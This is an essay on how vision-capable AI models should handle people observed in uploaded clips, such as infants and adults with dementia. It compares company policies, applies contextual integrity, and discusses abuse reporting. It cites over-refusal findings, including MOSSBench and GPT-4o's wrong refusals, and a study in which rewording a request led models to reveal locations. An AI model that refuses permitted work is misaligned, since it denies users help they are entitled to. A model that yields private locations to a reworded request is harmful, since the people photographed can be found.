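OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and its usage policies set out what customers may do with them. OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wants models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Instructions often don't cover what a model should say about a video of someone's grandmother. One of the document's five core values is care, which includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following social norms, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in practice, though the rules that no user can override now put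 more emphasis on not exposing private personal information.

An earlier version, from October 2025, shows how such rules can conflict. OpenAI (2025) told its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. But it also let the models analyse sensitive material that the user had supplied, and told them to assume that the user had the right to supply it. In one example, a model turns an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. A father who uploads a clip of his son has also supplied the material. However, the models were not supposed to add sensitive content that was not in the upload, and a diagnosis is arguably an addition.

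Under another rule, the model should interrupt if live video showed something that could imminently injure or kill the user. Taken literally, this rule doesn't cover a baby rolling towards the edge of a changing table while his father talks to the model, although a more general rule about preventing imminent harm presumably does.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are stricter about surveillance. Customers may not monitor or profile people's private information without their authorisation. They may not build face databases without consent, identify people remotely in public spaces in real time, or classify people by their traits or biometric data, including by inferring "sensitive attributes". Read literally, the last ban would stop a mother from asking whether her baby shows signs of autism. OpenAI probably doesn't intend that, since the ban is listed alongside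 those on social scoring and profiling, but the wording makes no exception for her.

The policy also relies on the observed person's own authorisation, which an infant can't give, and it doesn't mention anyone who could give it on the infant's behalf. Its rules on young people deal with sexual exploitation and with teenagers who use the products. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) likewise describe recent changes to the Model Spec concerning young people as guidance for conversations with teenagers. The usage policies don't address adults without capacity, except perhaps through a general ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

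OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s prohibited practices requirements* lists the traits that customers may not infer by categorising people's biometric data. The list includes race, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, but not health. This ban would therefore not apply to a system that sorted residents by their apparent degree of dementia, though the system would still have to satisfy data protection law and the EU AI Act's other rules.

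Anthropic relies more on judgement than on lists. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes the model's principals, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and users, from other people. Claude should give weight to its principals' instructions and act on their behalf. It should care about other people's wellbeing without representing them. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but shouldn't argue for them.

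Anthropic's guidance comes closer than OpenAI's policies to recognising that the observed person has interests. But it mainly describes people who take part in a conversation, such as the other party to a translation, and a baby in a clip does not. The clip counts as a "conversational input", like a document or a search result, and the guidance on such inputs is about whether to trust them. The general instruction to consider the interests of non-principals can reasonably extend to the baby, though the guidance on inputs doesn't mention him.

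Anthropic's usage policy, effective September 2025, bans tracking someone's location or emotional state without consent and gives facial recognition as an example. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Neither explains who can consent for an infant or a person with advanced dementia. Parents have to monitor babies, who can't consent, so a literal reading of Google's rule would make nearly every baby monitor a violation. Companies can rely on common sense to avoid that result, but it is less help when a daughter and a son disagree about whether to monitor their mother who has dementia.

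### One clip, three recipients

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity partly to explain why people object to some uses of information that isn't secret. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and later work, Nissenbaum compares a flow of information with the norms of its setting by looking at five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
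- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves, such as in confidence, for payment or because the law requires it

Suppose a childminder films two-year-old Leo tripping four times as he crosses her living room. Leo is always the person being observed, but the other details can change.

| Recipient | Sender | What the recipient learns | Transmission principle | Does it fit? |
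|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo's mother | His childminder | How he walks | Carers tell parents about problems | Yes |
| A health insurer | His mother | Signs of a possible disorder | To support one claim for physiotherapy | Yes, for that claim only |
| A stranger | An aunt who posted the clip | How he walks and perhaps where he lives | None that his parents accepted | No |

If the insurer instead finds the aunt's post and uses it to set the family's premium, the subject and the recipient stay the same, but the transmission principle changes, and most people would object. OpenAI bars customers from automating high-stakes insurance decisions without human review, but that rule doesn't settle whether the insurer should have used the clip at all.

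A model's answer is also a flow of information, so it needs its own justification even when the clip it is based on reached the right person. The childminder had permission to show Leo's mother how he walks, but when she uploads the clip, the model may send her a different type of information, such as an estimate of his risk of a muscle disease. The model's provider also receives the clip, on terms that Leo's mother probably hasn't read.

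Nissenbaum's theory works best where norms are settled, as they are between childminders and parents. People haven't yet had time to develop norms for asking a model about a home video. If millions of people start doing it, it may come to seem normal even if it was never good for the people in the videos. The theory can partly deal with this, because it also lets people ask whether a new practice serves the purposes and values of the setting. The purpose of a clinic is to make people well, for instance, and a new flow of information may serve that purpose better than an old rule of silence.

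In practice, a model can see the subject and much of the information in the clip. But it usually has to rely on the user, who may be lying, to identify the sender, the user's relationship to Leo and the terms on which the user received the clip.

### Why the observed person might deserve care of her own

Leo has an interest in both how accurately a model labels him and how people use the label. A wrong label may lead his parents to keep him off the climbing frame for a year, and a correct one may do the same or may get him treatment. More can depend on the label for an older person, since a report that a woman can no longer manage her kitchen may contribute to a decision to move her out of her house.

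An adult who hears a false claim about herself can usually dispute it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a similar reason for publishing the company's rules, which is that people need to understand how AI treats them and be able to question it. A person in a video clip can't dispute what a model says about her if she doesn't know that anyone asked, and a ten-month-old couldn't dispute it even if she knew.

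The user does not always speak for the person being observed. A user may be a parent with authority over the child's care, or a cousin, an employer or an ex-partner. Even a real proxy has authority only for certain purposes. The Mental Capacity Act gives Peter's daughter no power to keep the camera up for her own benefit. A model that considered only what its user wants would follow a proxy even when the proxy exceeded that authority.

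It seems to follow that a model should consider the observed person for her own sake, as well as because the user cares about her. This argument doesn't require settling whether software can owe anyone a duty, because the duty can belong to the provider, which chooses how to train the model and knows that people will ask about others.

It is harder to say how much care this requires. Anthropic's negotiation example suggests fairly little: the model is honest about the other party but doesn't take her side. But a party to a negotiation can speak for herself and often has an adviser, while Leo has neither advantage. A paediatrician, who has separate duties to the child, might be a better comparison, except that she can examine him, ask questions, keep a record and see him again next week. A model that assumed her authority without being able to do any of these things would be a danger to him.

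A plausible middle position involves restraint more than advocacy. The model would draw no firmer conclusion about Leo than the clip supports, mention evidence in his favour as well as against him, and refuse to help someone use the clip to harm him, but it wouldn't act as his guardian. If the user is a good parent, she loses almost nothing, because she wants an accurate answer too.

### Three objections

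A model can't verify a user's relationship to the person it observes. Anyone can type "my daughter", and an honest mother can't prove it in a chat window. In 2025, OpenAI told its models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This is sensible, because a liar would give a better answer. If a model's care for the observed person depends on knowing who is asking, it seems to protect that person only from users who tell the truth.

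A model can often choose a good response without verifying who is asking. Anthropic recommends thinking about everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that works best across all of them. To use invented figures, suppose 10,000 people upload a clip and ask whether a baby's breathing looks normal. Nearly all of them are looking after the baby, and the rest gain nothing worth having from the answer. Now suppose 10,000 people upload a photo of an unknown child and ask for her name. Even if 9,990 are merely curious, they lose very little from a refusal, while the other ten could do terrible harm with the name. Verification matters when an honest user badly needs the answer and a dishonest one could use it to hurt someone.

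A second objection is that caution can also harm people. Anthropic tells its model that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. The parents of a baby with cerebral palsy may have no reason to suspect it, and a model that won't discuss how their baby moves could delay his treatment by months. Caution also keeps everyday information from blind people. In 2023 The New York Times interviewed Jonathan Mosen, a blind man in New Zealand who had been using an early version of GPT-4 to describe pictures. After OpenAI restricted what the model would tell users about faces, he got a message that faces had been hidden for privacy reasons. Mosen thought he should have the same access to that information as a sighted person.

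A careful description and some advice can give most of the worried parents what they need, so a model can show restraint without refusing. Mosen's complaint is harder to answer. A sighted man can see that the woman waving at him looks annoyed, and nobody thinks he has invaded her privacy. A model that describes her frown to a blind man only tells him what other people in the room can see. This reasoning doesn't extend to her name if she is a stranger, because the sighted man wouldn't know it either. He would recognize an old friend, so the fair solution is probably to let blind users store the faces of friends who agree, although the system would still have to scan everybody else, as with Meta's NameTag.

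The third objection is that the user should be the judge. Under the new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz reads it, a model should warn people who seem to be making a mistake but shouldn't replace their judgement with its own. The document warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. A mother who asks about her son may resent software that withholds the answer on his behalf.

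She would have a point, particularly if the model hid what it was doing. A model that notices something and gives a bland reply to protect the child has deceived his mother and appointed itself his proxy. It would do better to tell her that it won't estimate the likelihood of autism from a clip, and why. But the objection is weaker when the user isn't the mother. Anthropic asks its model to respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", and a neighbour's baby is within only his parents' purview. Respect for the user's autonomy is a strong reason to answer questions about the user, but a weaker one to answer questions about other people.

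### How models behave in tests

These documents describe what the companies want from their models. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes this line and advises readers that only using the models will show how closely they follow the spec.

Models can infer a good deal about people from photos. For *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe and colleagues (2024) collected ordinary photos posted on Reddit, most of which didn't show the poster. The best model, GPT-4V, correctly inferred attributes such as the poster's age, sex, occupation and location up to 77.6% of the time. Some attributes are easy to guess (a random guess at sex is right half the time), so the average somewhat overstates the model's ability, but it is still striking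 for photos of living rooms and desks.

Location may matter more for safety. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 50 photos of people in realistic private settings. The model located 60% of the photos to within a mile, using clues such as street layout and front garden design. With only 50 photos, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. o3 came out in early 2025, so current models are probably better at this unless their developers have restrained them.

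A model's ability to work out where a photo was taken would worry people less if the model gave vaguer answers when the context called for them. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (2026) used Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity to test whether 14 models adjusted how precisely they named a place to suit the picture. A person, for example, might name a landmark freely but be less exact about where someone was attending a protest. The models often revealed more than people considered appropriate, and users could get them to reveal more by rewording the request.

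Companies have had more success in stopping models from naming people. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports OpenAI's test of requests to identify a speaker by voice. The released model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, up from 83% in an earlier version. It also wrongly refused 17% of the requests it should have answered, such as naming the person famous for a quotation read aloud. OpenAI wrote and scored the test itself, but it reported both kinds of error, which is better than publishing only a refusal rate.

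Over-refusal can be much worse than that. *MOSSBench* (2024) gave models 300 harmless requests with pictures that could seem risky at first sight, and some models refused as many as 76% of them. The researchers chose requests likely to confuse a model, so ordinary users would have met far fewer refusals, and newer models have been trained differently. OpenAI says that in September 2025 it changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to "safe completion", meaning that a model should give whatever part of an answer is safe instead of declining.

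The same model can refuse harmless requests and also reveal private information. Its refusals often seem to depend on whether a request includes something that looks dangerous, such as a weapon in the picture. A front garden looks harmless, but it can reveal an address. Making a model more cautious overall could therefore frustrate parents with more refusals without protecting anyone in the pictures.

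A more useful test would keep the clip the same and change one sentence about who is asking. Researchers could take 100 clips of infants and older people and pair each with three users, such as a parent, an employer and a stranger. A good model should tell the parent more than the stranger, but if it describes what the clip shows, it should give all three the same description. The researchers would have to run each request several times. Verdicts can vary from run to run, as they did in Li and colleagues' autism tests, so a single changed answer might have nothing to do with the user.

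### A parent asks whether a ten-month-old is autistic

A mother uploads a 40-second video of her son on a rug with a stacking toy. In it, she calls his name three times and he doesn't turn round. She asks the model whether he is autistic.

The model can describe what happened, including any evidence against autism. The baby didn't turn when she called, but a few seconds later he looked up at her and smiled, and he held out a ring to her. The model can infer very little from this, because babies ignore their names when they are busy, and some don't hear well. A hearing check would be a good suggestion, even if nobody believes he is autistic. The model can also explain which signs a health visitor or paediatrician would look for over the coming months, and say that a baby who loses skills should see a doctor soon.

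If a mother shows a model a short clip of her son and asks how likely he is to be autistic, one honest option is to tell her that about three children in 100 are autistic, and that a clip this short barely changes the figure for him. Refusing to give a number would leave her to imagine one. A made-up 35% would be worse, because she would treat it as a test result. Even SenseToKnow, an app built to detect autism in older children, would be wrong about most of the children it flagged at ordinary rates of autism.

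Some people will think this answer too timid, because a friend who was a paediatrician would probably share her hunch, and the mother could take it as a hunch. But the friend can pick the baby up, see how he responds to her and ring his mother a few days later, which the model can't do. Others will think that even a list of signs will have the mother watching him anxiously for months. That worry seems overdone, because she is already anxious and can find a much worse list in a minute.

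The case is different if the user is the boy's aunt, who filmed him at a family lunch, and his parents aren't worried. She can't take him to a doctor or consent to an assessment, and she would hear an opinion about him before they did. The model can still give her general information about development and help her work out how to raise the subject kindly, but it should be more reluctant to assess the clip. A reasonable person could disagree, because relatives often notice a problem before parents do, and an aunt with something specific to point to may persuade them to get help. If the model does describe the clip to her, it should at least avoid giving any opinion on autism, and it should suggest that she show the clip to his parents.

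### A daughter asks whether her mother's dementia is getting worse

A woman looks after her mother, who has been diagnosed with dementia and lives alone. She uploads two clips from a kitchen camera, one from March and one from October. Both show her mother making tea.

In March, her mother made the tea in four minutes. In October she took eleven minutes, opened the same cupboard three times, and switched the kettle on with no water in it. From this comparison, the model can reasonably infer that she found the task harder in October.

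Two mornings can differ for reasons other than worsening dementia, such as a bad night, a urinary infection, a new tablet or someone moving the cups. If she became much more confused over a few days, she may have delirium, a sudden and often treatable state of confusion, and she needs a doctor promptly. Telling her daughter this is probably the most valuable thing the model could do. It should also mention the empty kettle, since a cheap kettle may lack an automatic cut-off. It should not assign a stage of dementia or decide whether she can go on living alone, which depends on her home, her wishes and the help available.

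Suppose a daughter asks a model to time her mother making tea in video clips. Her mother didn't ask for this, so the model could suggest talking to her about the clips. She may have noticed the trouble herself and may know the reason for it. Some carers would find the suggestion patronising, and a daughter who has just come home from a night shift may already have had that conversation five times. The model should keep the suggestion to one sentence and drop it if the daughter explains her situation.

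Suppose instead that the daughter wants the analysis for a dispute with her brother over who should control their mother's money. The model should describe the clips in the same way. But the daughter now has an interest in the answer that may conflict with her mother's. If the model writes a persuasive summary of the October clip, it will help build a case against a woman who can't reply. Trouble with a kettle is also poor evidence about whether she can manage money, because a person can lack capacity for one decision and have it for another.

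The model could offer a neutral account of both clips, including what her mother still managed, and recommend an independent assessment of whether her mother can handle her own finances. This is better than preparing a one-sided case for a family argument over text messages, although there is a good argument for doing that, since lawyers do it all the time and the brother can hire a lawyer too. In court, somebody hears the other side and a judge can order a report on the mother, but a family argument over text messages has no such protection.

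### A stranger asks for the name of a child in a park

A man uploads a photo of a girl of about five on a swing, and asks who she is. He gives no reason.

The model can describe the swing, the trees and a child in a red coat. It shouldn't try to name her, and refusing to match her face isn't enough, because her school jumper may have a crest and a street sign may be visible behind the railings. If the model worked out the park and the school, it would give the man most of what he needed to find her, even if it declined to identify her. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that models can do this from much less. An agent that can search the web could also look for the school's newsletter.

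If a man shows a model a photo of a girl and asks for her name, almost everyone would agree that the model should refuse, but people may disagree about the tone of the refusal. He may be a grandfather who thought he recognised a neighbour's child, or a photographer who wants to send her parents the picture. A model that accuses him of bad intentions will be wrong most of the time. It can tell him that it doesn't identify children from photos, and suggest that he ask the adult who is with her.

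Now suppose the girl is alone and crying, and the man writes that she seems lost. He needs help quickly, so the model should tell him to stay with her where other people can see them, ask her name, and alert the park staff or call the police. A face search would add little, since her parents are probably within a few hundred metres and the police can help if they aren't.

A lost girl's coat may have a label with a phone number, put there by her parents in case she got lost. A model should read it out to a blind man who has found her. He may be lying about being blind, but if he can see and is standing beside her, he can read the label himself, so the model tells him nothing new. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2025 to let its models transform sensitive material that users already had. The reasoning fails if the photo was taken from across the park with a long lens, because the model might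 enlarge and sharpen a label that the man couldn't read. In that case, it should refer him to the police and not read the label, even though an honest man may find this absurd.

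## When a recording suggests abuse or illness

A father uploads three flash photographs of his eight-month-old daughter and asks only which would make the best Christmas card. In all three, her right pupil is red and her left is white. The angle of the light often causes this, but a white pupil can also be a sign of retinoblastoma, an eye cancer of early childhood.

An incidental finding is something important that someone discovers while looking for something else, such as the self-harm and seizures that hospital staff noticed while watching for falls. Abuse can turn up in the same way, but the person who would normally be told may have committed it.

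### What doctors do with findings nobody asked for

If a radiologist checking a child's scan for a fracture sees a probable tumour, the radiologist tells the doctor who ordered the scan. That doctor tells the parents without first asking whether they want to know. If the parents refuse urgent treatment that would probably work, the doctor can go to court.

Genetics has more explicit rules. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics listed 56 genes that laboratories should check whenever they sequenced a patient's genes for another reason. Harmful variants in these genes cause serious conditions that doctors can often prevent or treat. Geneticists now call such results secondary findings, because the laboratory looks for them deliberately. The College wanted laboratories to report these variants whatever the patient's age. At first patients could not decline the extra analysis,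 but after objections the College changed its advice in 2014 to let patients, or parents on a child's behalf, opt out before the test.

The list includes genes with variants that raise the risk of breast cancer in adulthood, even though the usual advice is not to test children for adult-onset conditions. The College reasoned that a girl with such a variant has probably inherited it from a parent, who may not know and could die of a preventable cancer while the girl is still young. One can object that this uses a child's test to screen her parents, but she has a large interest in their survival.

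When an adult lacks capacity, the doctor tells whoever is involved in deciding about her care, and the usual standards apply to the decision. Suppose a scan after a fall shows a small lump in the thyroid of a 90-year-old woman with advanced dementia. Such lumps are common and mostly harmless, and a biopsy would frighten her, so leaving it alone may well be in her best interests. If the scan instead shows bleeding around her brain, her son can't reasonably decline to discuss it. A proxy has the most freedom to decline before anyone has looked for a problem, and the least once someone has found one that is urgent and treatable.

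### Findings from a home camera or a chatbot

In 2013 a US presidential commission on bioethics recommended that doctors, researchers and direct-to-consumer testing companies anticipate incidental findings and tell people beforehand what they would do about them. A baby monitor company could easily follow this advice, because it decides what its software looks for. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every finding in advance, since a user may upload anything.

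Medicine also relies on follow-up examinations, which a model can suggest but not carry out. Volunteering a finding therefore makes most sense when the possible illness is serious and treatable and a check is quick. The white pupil meets these conditions because early treatment can save the girl's sight and her life, and a doctor can look at her eye in a few minutes. The model should answer the question about the card, then tell the father what it noticed, that the cause is often harmless, and that a doctor should check her eyes promptly.

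A hunch from the same photographs that the girl might be autistic does not meet any of these criteria well enough for the model to mention it. A model should be even more reluctant to volunteer findings about a bystander's health, because the user has no authority over it. If the girl's grandfather is in the background with a slight tremor, he can raise it with his doctor. But if he is on live video and one side of his face has just dropped, he may be having a stroke, and the model should tell the user to call an ambulance.

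The father could instruct the model to work only on the Christmas card. That would be a good reason to withhold an unreliable prediction, but a weak reason not to mention a possible cancer. He can read the warning in a minute, and his daughter may have no one else to take her to a doctor.

### Who must report abuse

American law requires some people to report suspected child abuse to the authorities. The Children's Bureau's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023) found that about 46 states name professions with this duty, most often health workers, teachers, social workers and police. About 17 states require anyone who suspects abuse to report it, and some of these also name professions. In the other states, anyone may report suspected abuse.

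A mandated reporter must typically act once she suspects abuse or has reason to believe it has happened, even without proof. The NCJFCJ, an association of American family court judges, advises people who are unsure to speak to a supervisor immediately. Its *Mandatory Reporting in Plain English* (2026) warns that reporting can be "devastating for a family".

Most states also have reporting laws for older or dependent adults, though these vary more. Under federal law, the owners, staff and contractors of most American nursing homes must tell the police if they reasonably suspect a crime against a resident. They must report within two hours if the resident is seriously injured, and within 24 hours otherwise. This duty could cover a firm that a home hires to review its camera footage. In England, a council must make enquiries if it has reasonable cause to suspect that an adult with care needs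 is at risk of abuse and that those needs prevent her from protecting herself. Unlike a child, an adult with capacity can usually refuse the help that follows.

These laws apply to people. Software has no profession and can't be prosecuted, so a model that detects a bruise and doesn't mention it breaks no reporting law. The people around it may still have duties. A nursery worker who asks a model about a mark on a child's arm still has to report her own suspicion, even if the model classifies the mark as harmless. In a state where everyone must report, an employee of the provider who reviews the clip might also have to report, although she may be far away and not know where the child lives.

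The nearest precedents concern people who handle other people's pictures. The Children's Bureau lists nine states in which photo processors must report sexual images of children they come across, and five with a similar rule for computer technicians. These workers can make terrible mistakes even without software. *Caution*, in the ABA Journal, describes a Utah case in which a Walgreens photo technician reported a picture of a man kissing a naked baby. Police arrested both parents, the authorities removed the child from the home, and the father was deported. Prosecutors later dropped the charges because about 30 other pictures taken at the same time showed a proud father.

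### What online providers must report

US federal law places a separate and much narrower duty on online providers, who must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know it is on their service. Reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to the law firm Orrick (2024), the duty covers electronic communication services and remote computing services. In 2024 the U.S. Congress extended it to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, and raised the fines, which had been at most $150,000 for a first offence. Under the current U.S. Code, a provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that.

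The law doesn't require a provider to monitor its users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan", in the words of the U.S. Code. This protects privacy, but a company that never looks will rarely have anything to report. The law firm Traverse Legal says in *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* that AI companies that inspect prompts and uploads need to know when doing so creates a duty to report, and that other kinds of illegal content may carry no such duty. The federal law on sexual abuse material doesn't require a provider to report a video of someone shaking a baby, for example.

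Many large providers search for child sexual abuse material anyway. In *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), OpenAI says it checks text, images and audio in real time and reports any attempt to upload such material.

### A father's photographs

The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes the best-known mistake by such a system. On a Friday night in February 2021, Mark, a father in San Francisco, noticed that his young son's penis was swollen and painful, and photographed it with his Android phone to track the swelling. His wife arranged a video consultation for the next morning, and a nurse asked for pictures in advance. Mark's wife sent some close-ups from his phone to her own and uploaded them to the health care provider's messaging system.

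Mark's phone also backed the pictures up to Google automatically. Older detection software could only match copies of known abuse images, but in 2018 Google developed an AI tool that could recognise new ones. It flagged Mark's pictures. According to The New York Times, a human moderator would then have reviewed them before Google reported them to the CyberTipline.

Two days after taking the photographs, Mark lost his Google account. He lost more than a decade of emails and contacts, the record of his son's first years and, because Google was also his phone company, his phone number. Without the number and the email address, he couldn't get the security codes for his other accounts. He appealed and explained the infection. A few days later, Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason.

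The police obtained warrants for Mark's searches, location history, messages, photos and videos within a week of the photographs. He learned this from a letter in December. The investigator had concluded that "no crime occurred", but had been unable to tell him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report and appealed again, unsuccessfully. Much the same happened that weekend to a father in Houston, known as Cassio, whose paediatrician had asked for pictures of his son. A detective cleared him quickly, but Google didn't restore his account either.

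Google stood by both decisions. Its head of child safety operations, Claire Lilley, said reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's pictures. They had also found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video, but thought it probably showed a happy morning with his wife and son. EFF objected that Google had gone through all his family photographs because its software had made a mistake.

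The reporter who saw Mark's pictures thought it understandable that Google flagged them, since they were explicit photographs of a child's genitals. They were innocent because the nurse had asked for them, but the pictures didn't show that. A human reviewer who sees only the pictures will therefore tend to make the same mistake as the software. The police cleared both fathers because they could look at the circumstances.

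It is hard to tell how common such cases are. In *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, Google claims an "incredibly low false positive rate". But it attributes this to matching uploads against confirmed material, and Mark's pictures were new. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts in 2021, so an error rate of one in 1,000 would have affected about 270 people.

### What Google changed

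Google announced changes to its appeals process in late 2022. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023) describes a Colorado mother whose nine-year-old had used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. She got her Google account back after four months, once The New York Times had raised her case with the company.

A year later the newspaper reported, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, on Jennifer Watkins, an Australian mother whose seven-year-old son had filmed his bottom for a dare. Google told her she had lost her account because of child exploitation, which is more than it had told Mark. It still rejected her appeals for over a month, then restored the account a day after a reporter asked about it. Dave Willner, who has worked on safety at several large technology companies, said such appeals are difficult because paedophiles collect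 and share pictures that parents took innocently. He added that a company that makes hundreds of thousands of these decisions a year is bound to get some wrong.

Google's current policy, set out on its help pages, is better, at least as written. Google says that a person reviews all newly identified material before the company acts, that it may give a warning or restrict some products instead of disabling the whole account, and that it reviews each appeal up to two times. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* relays an update from the reporter, Kashmir Hill, that neither Mark nor Cassio recovered his account, though one retrieved some data from what Google had given the police.

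People can still lose their accounts by accident. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer who uploaded a widely used training dataset to his Google Drive without knowing it contained abuse images. He reported it to a child safety organisation, but Google locked him out of his account for months.

### Going over the user's head

When a model detects possible abuse, its user will usually be someone who lives with the victim or looks after her. If the user is the abuser, an alert will warn him, and he may delete the video or stop taking her to the doctor. An infant can't ask anyone else for help, and a woman with advanced dementia may not be believed if she does. This is the strongest reason for alerting someone other than the user. The case for hidden cameras in hospital is similar, although the doctors there already had good grounds for suspicion.

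A model may have only one picture of a blue-grey patch on a baby's back. The patch could be a bruise, which is a recognised warning sign of abuse in babies who can't yet crawl, or a birthmark that looks like one. Many babies have these birthmarks, especially babies with darker skin, so an automatic alert would probably send investigators to families from some ethnic groups more often than others. Older people who have thin skin or take blood thinners can bruise from being helped out of a chair.

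When abuse is rare among the recordings, even an accurate detector can produce more false flags than correct ones, as happens in screening. Suppose users upload a million clips of infants a month, 500 of which show signs of real abuse. A detector that finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would produce 400 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones. If human reviewers then dismissed nine-tenths of the false flags and kept nine-tenths of the correct ones, the provider would report 360 abused children and 500 innocent families every month. These figures are invented, and some people will think that finding 360 abused children justifies reporting 500 innocent families. But the reviewers might do much worse than this, because the clips that mislead the software may mislead them too.

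Families may also stop seeking medical help. Mark took his photographs because his son was in pain and a nurse wanted to see them. Parents who have heard his story may decide not to send such pictures, particularly if they could lose their right to stay in the country because of an investigation. The number who would do so is unknown. Abusers can also avoid a reporting system by not uploading anything, so the system could deter many innocent parents from sending pictures, as well as most of the guilty ones.

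Failing to report a warning sign can also cause harm. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether to tell the police. The account's owner later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI wrote to a Canadian minister that it had banned the account but had found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. It has since changed its rules and, according to The Logic, says it would now refer that account. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that the company also promised to notify police even if a user names no target or time.

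### Four possible responses

A provider can have its model alert the user to signs of abuse or illness, with or without urging them to get help. The provider can also refer the case to human reviewers or notify the authorities.

| Response | Main advantage | Main weakness | What developers' policies provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the user | Quick, and private if the suspicion is wrong | Useless or worse if the user is the abuser | Anthropic wants its model to volunteer information the user would want |
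| Urge the user to seek help | A doctor can examine the person | The user may not go | OpenAI points users to support; Anthropic's model must mention emergency services when life is at risk |
| Pass it to human reviewers | They can dismiss obvious mistakes | Strangers see the recording, usually without its context | OpenAI and Anthropic both use reviewers for serious threats |
| Notify the authorities | Can protect someone with no other help | A mistake can bring police to an innocent family | Both may do so to prevent serious harm |

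Policies on review and police referral mostly deal with what users say or plan. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that OpenAI said in 2025 it might refer a case to police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company now uses structured criteria to assess the risk in a limited number of cases, and sometimes contacts other people who are "best positioned to help". OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It gave no baseline, so readers can't tell whether that is too many or too few.

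Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share data with police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida woman who told Claude she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office and then that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team reported them, and deputies arrested her. She said she used AI like a diary. A man in San Francisco whom Anthropic reported for threatening its chief executive said he had been joking. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) criticizes the company for publishing no threshold for these decisions, but doesn't argue that it should have kept quiet.

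In both cases, employees of the company decided to call the police. For now, Anthropic's constitution tells the model to rule out reporting people on its own initiative, because its judgement isn't yet good enough and mistakes could do great harm. That seems right for suspected abuse. A model can't visit the house, and it might report thousands of families before anyone noticed that it was mistaking birthmarks for bruises.

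Urging the user to take the baby to a doctor is useful because the doctor can examine her, ask how she got the mark and check her records. If the doctor then suspects abuse, American law requires the doctor to report it, so the report comes from someone who has seen the child. An abuser may not take the baby to a doctor. But many worried users are other people, such as a grandmother or a childminder, and a model can tell them that they may report their concern themselves and explain how.

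A provider should reserve human review for recordings that plainly show an assault or in which the user admits to one. It shouldn't warn the attacker that it is sending such a recording to reviewers, but it can explain the rule to all its users in advance. If the reviewers agree that the recording shows an assault or an admission, and the victim still appears to be in danger, the reviewers should notify the authorities and send any context they have, including the user's explanation. They shouldn't permanently close the user's account while the police are still deciding whether anything happened.

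Some settings allow a better choice of who receives an alert. A care home that uses AI cameras can send alerts about suspected abuse to a safeguarding manager outside the unit, rather than to the person on shift, who may be responsible for the abuse. Families can name someone in advance to receive alerts about a parent with dementia. But these alerts can fail. ChatGPT has safeguards meant to warn parents when a teenager may be suicidal, and Chakarian (2026) reported in October, in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, that they had failed to do so. A family that relies on alerts may check less often, so it is worse off than before if an alert never comes.
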